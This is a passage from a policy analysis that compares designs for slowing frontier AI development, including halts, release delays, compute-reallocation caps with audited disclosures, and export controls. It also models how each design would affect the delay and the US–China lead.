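If governments could enforce such a halt on both research and chips, it would leave the least overhang of any design, because neither input would improve much. It would also have no expiry date for rivals to prepare for. But MIRI itself acknowledges that the halt is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy.

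Research is the hardest part to stop because some of it needs few chips. felipecalerof expects that limiting what companies, start-ups and academics may study would take a great deal of enforcement and be politically difficult. If only law-abiding researchers stop, a secret project can gain on them.

### Holding back finished models

Companies could also keep training as usual but wait longer before releasing each model. ChinaTalk argues that American companies would lose little of their lead over China this way. Suppose Chinese developers gain about six months by learning from American models. If American companies hold each model back for another six months, Chinese developers have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

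ChinaTalk doesn't count delaying the release of models as slowing AI down, since capability inside the companies grows as fast as before. Computing power stays in use, but finished models accumulate. A company can use its best system for its own research long before releasing it. If the danger comes from AI systems that help build their successors, a release delay does nothing to reduce it.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests an agreed minimum time between each company's frontier releases. The companies would lengthen it in steps, and could shorten it again if an outsider did not keep to it. This is easier to reverse than a complete stop. But if the companies kept training between releases, shortening the interval would mostly lead them to release models they had already finished.

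One of the AI Futures Project's August proposals almost reverses the release delay. Companies could release new models, but could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually have access to a model before that model helped build the next one. The project expects this rule to slow progress less than compute limits would at lower capabilities, and more at higher ones. When the rule ends, researchers gain nine months' worth of improvement in their AI assistants, however long the rule was in force, though late in a takeoff that improvement could be enormous.

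### Moving computing power out of research

A ceiling on training runs leaves most research unrestricted. Final training runs use only about a tenth of the computing power that goes into research and development, according to felipecalerof, though that estimate comes from one company in one year. Researchers can therefore keep developing methods that they cannot yet use in large runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this buildup a "software overhang". Other countries could steal or learn the unused methods before large runs resume.

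Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore propose limiting the research itself. Each company would regularly publish how it uses its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The company would then use a smaller share to make its systems more capable and a larger share to serve customers and do safety work. The table shows their example of a moderate shift.

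| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The starting point is realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, and that serving paying customers took at most 27%.

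To produce the figures, a company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. It would convert the time on different chips into a common unit and classify each job. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't improve capabilities. It also calls for false reports to carry real legal liability.

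They concede that the basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company with a 15% limit might be using 21% for capabilities. Its research would then be about 18% faster than the rule allows, if speed rises with the square root of computing power.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first defining thresholds at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous, and slowing down only when a developer crosses one. The government would then give companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but it relies on someone noticing in time that a developer has crossed a threshold.

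### Why a 15% cap might delay AI by a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that could follow once AI systems can improve themselves. The AI Futures Project, where both work, used its own computer model of AI progress for its August proposals. It assumed that 5% of computing power still went to capabilities and that safety research helped capabilities as much as another 5% would.

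As a check on the estimate, which came from a different method, a simpler calculation using Gan's growth rates also gives about a year. Suppose a company's stock of chips doubles every six months. The cap cuts the share used for capabilities from 66% to 15%, a factor of 4.4. The stock takes 12.8 months to grow 4.4-fold, so under the cap the company's researchers always have the computing power they would have had 12.8 months earlier without it.

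For a distant milestone, the delay is therefore close to 12.8 months. It is shorter for a nearer one, because a company with 4.4 times less computing power still does research at 48% of its normal speed. A milestone 18 months away arrives 9.3 months late, and one 36 months away arrives 11.7 months late. The 48% figure follows from the square-root rule, which *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) again uses as its main case.

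The longest possible delay depends heavily on how fast the stock grows. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the maximum is about 19 months. A company that already spends much less than 66% on capabilities would lose less time.

Larsen and Dean aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S, an international agreement that MIRI has proposed.

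A cap on American companies alone would leave little room for error. By the earlier calculation from Parrack's figures, a leading American company needs about 14% of its computing power to match a Chinese rival's research speed, so a 15% cap would let it barely keep pace. The American company would lose ground if the rival also learned from its models.

### Could companies move the chips back at once?

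If the government lifted the cap without warning, a company could in principle put 4.4 times as much computing power into capabilities research the next day, and its research would run about twice as fast. The 4.4-fold increase stays the same however long the cap lasts, whereas under a fixed ceiling the possible jump in training compute grows every year.

Anthropic's filing suggests the switch could be quick. As Gan reports, the company describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use. But the company also warns in the filing that it might be left with unsuitable infrastructure if its needs changed. It would also have to withdraw services that customers rely on and give up the revenue, though that may not stop a company that believes superintelligence is only months away.

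The revenue could even add to the overhang. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it has, so it could probably sell them much of what the cap no longer allowed for research. It could then use the money to buy more chips, and would have more to move back to research later.

The AI Futures Project recognised this danger in August, but considered it less important for a domestic slowdown, which it expects to be short, than for an international agreement. This is reasonable for a one-year cap. But a sudden doubling of research speed is still a poor way to end the cap, and the government could avoid this by raising the cap in steps. If the cap rose by five percentage points a quarter, a company would take about two and a half years to return from 15% to 66%.

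Physical changes could also slow the return to large-scale training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the fast network between racks of servers, which carries about 400 gigabytes a second, with ordinary copper links that carry 100 megabytes a second. The servers could still send text to customers, but they would exchange data far too slowly to train a large model together. Reconnecting thousands of racks would take time, and inspectors might notice.

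A laboratory could also do more safety research without slowing its capabilities research. Gan considers a laboratory that takes the extra computing power from its customers instead. Every capability still arrives on its usual date, so there is no overhang. In his scenario, where the laboratory gives up at most 11.5% of its customer services, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. Gan again assumes that safety research works.

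### Protecting a lead during the slowdown

A leader that slows down keeps more of its advantage if followers can't steal its models, copy their outputs or buy the same chips. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China because a longer lead gives the United States more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while quickly improving security might increase the American lead at superhuman levels. No one has tested this argument, and a slowdown can also shrink the lead by giving thieves more time. If a thief has a 3% chance each month of stealing the best model, keeping that model at the frontier for another year adds a 31% chance of theft.

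Security can also conflict with other parts of a slowdown. The same project calls for companies to publish their safety research, so that they have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety work. But followers can then read that research. Companies might also keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less useful.

Some evidence suggests that limits on copying have delayed Chinese models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that Z.AI did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned. One source blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay. However, the sources are anonymous. Z.AI also says that its smaller GLM-5.4, released that month, performs as well as models about three or four times its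 size, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

Followers may find other ways to copy. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

Export controls probably take longer to have an effect. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan expects limits on copying to affect smaller updates first, because developers use the copied data late in training. Limits on computing power would have more effect on the very large early training runs behind new flagship models.

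Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented computing makes up a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times.

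The six months in ChinaTalk's title depend on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Controls on China also don't protect American companies from each other.

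### Comparing the designs

| Design | What keeps improving | Who catches up | How it ends | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling on training compute | Chips and methods | Followers, up to the ceiling | Suddenly, on a date everyone knows | A large overhang |
| Rising ceiling | Chips and methods, with part of the gain in use | Followers whose runs grow faster than the ceiling | Gradually, if the schedule holds | A shorter delay |
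| Limit on chips | Methods | Mainly followers that can copy | Gradually, as companies install new chips | Less computing power for all users |
| Halt on frontier development | Very little, if enforcement works | Secret projects | When the field is confident it can continue safely | Heavy enforcement and delayed benefits |
| Delayed release | Everything inside the companies | Few; followers have less to copy | With a stock of finished models | Little protection from models in internal use |
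| Cap on the share for capabilities research | Chips, and methods more slowly | Developers that the cap doesn't cover | Suddenly, unless the cap rises in steps | Detailed audits |

Suppose A is six months ahead of B and a slowdown lasts two years. Without the slowdown, A would reach a milestone in month 18 and B in month 24. The next table applies Gan's growth rates to three of the designs. Its dates are derived from simple assumptions and are not forecasts.

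Research capacity normally doubles every year at both companies. B has about 71% of A's capacity, which would keep it six months behind. B copies nothing. The fixed ceiling is at A's present level, and neither company finds a way around it. The 15% cap applies to both companies, which move all their chips back on the day it ends. Under the chip limit, neither company's stock of chips grows for two years, and then growth resumes at the old rate.

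| Design | A reaches the milestone | B reaches the milestone | Lag in months | A's speed at the milestone (no slowdown = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Fixed ceiling | Month 30.5 | Month 32.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 15% cap | Month 25.6 | Month 29.7 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Chip limit | Month 30.3 | Month 40.6 | 10.3 | 0.5 |

The fixed ceiling and the chip limit both delay A by about a year, but they have opposite effects on its speed and its lead over B. After the ceiling, A passes the milestone at twice its normal speed, with B two months behind. After the chip limit, A passes it at half its normal speed, with B ten months behind. B could use those ten months to copy A's methods or steal its model, so keeping the longer lead depends more on good security.

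The 15% cap shortens the lag only because it ends suddenly. If the government kept it in place until both companies had passed the milestone, A would reach it in month 27.3 and B in month 34.4, about seven months apart. If the cap covered only A, B would still reach the milestone in month 24, about seven weeks before A.
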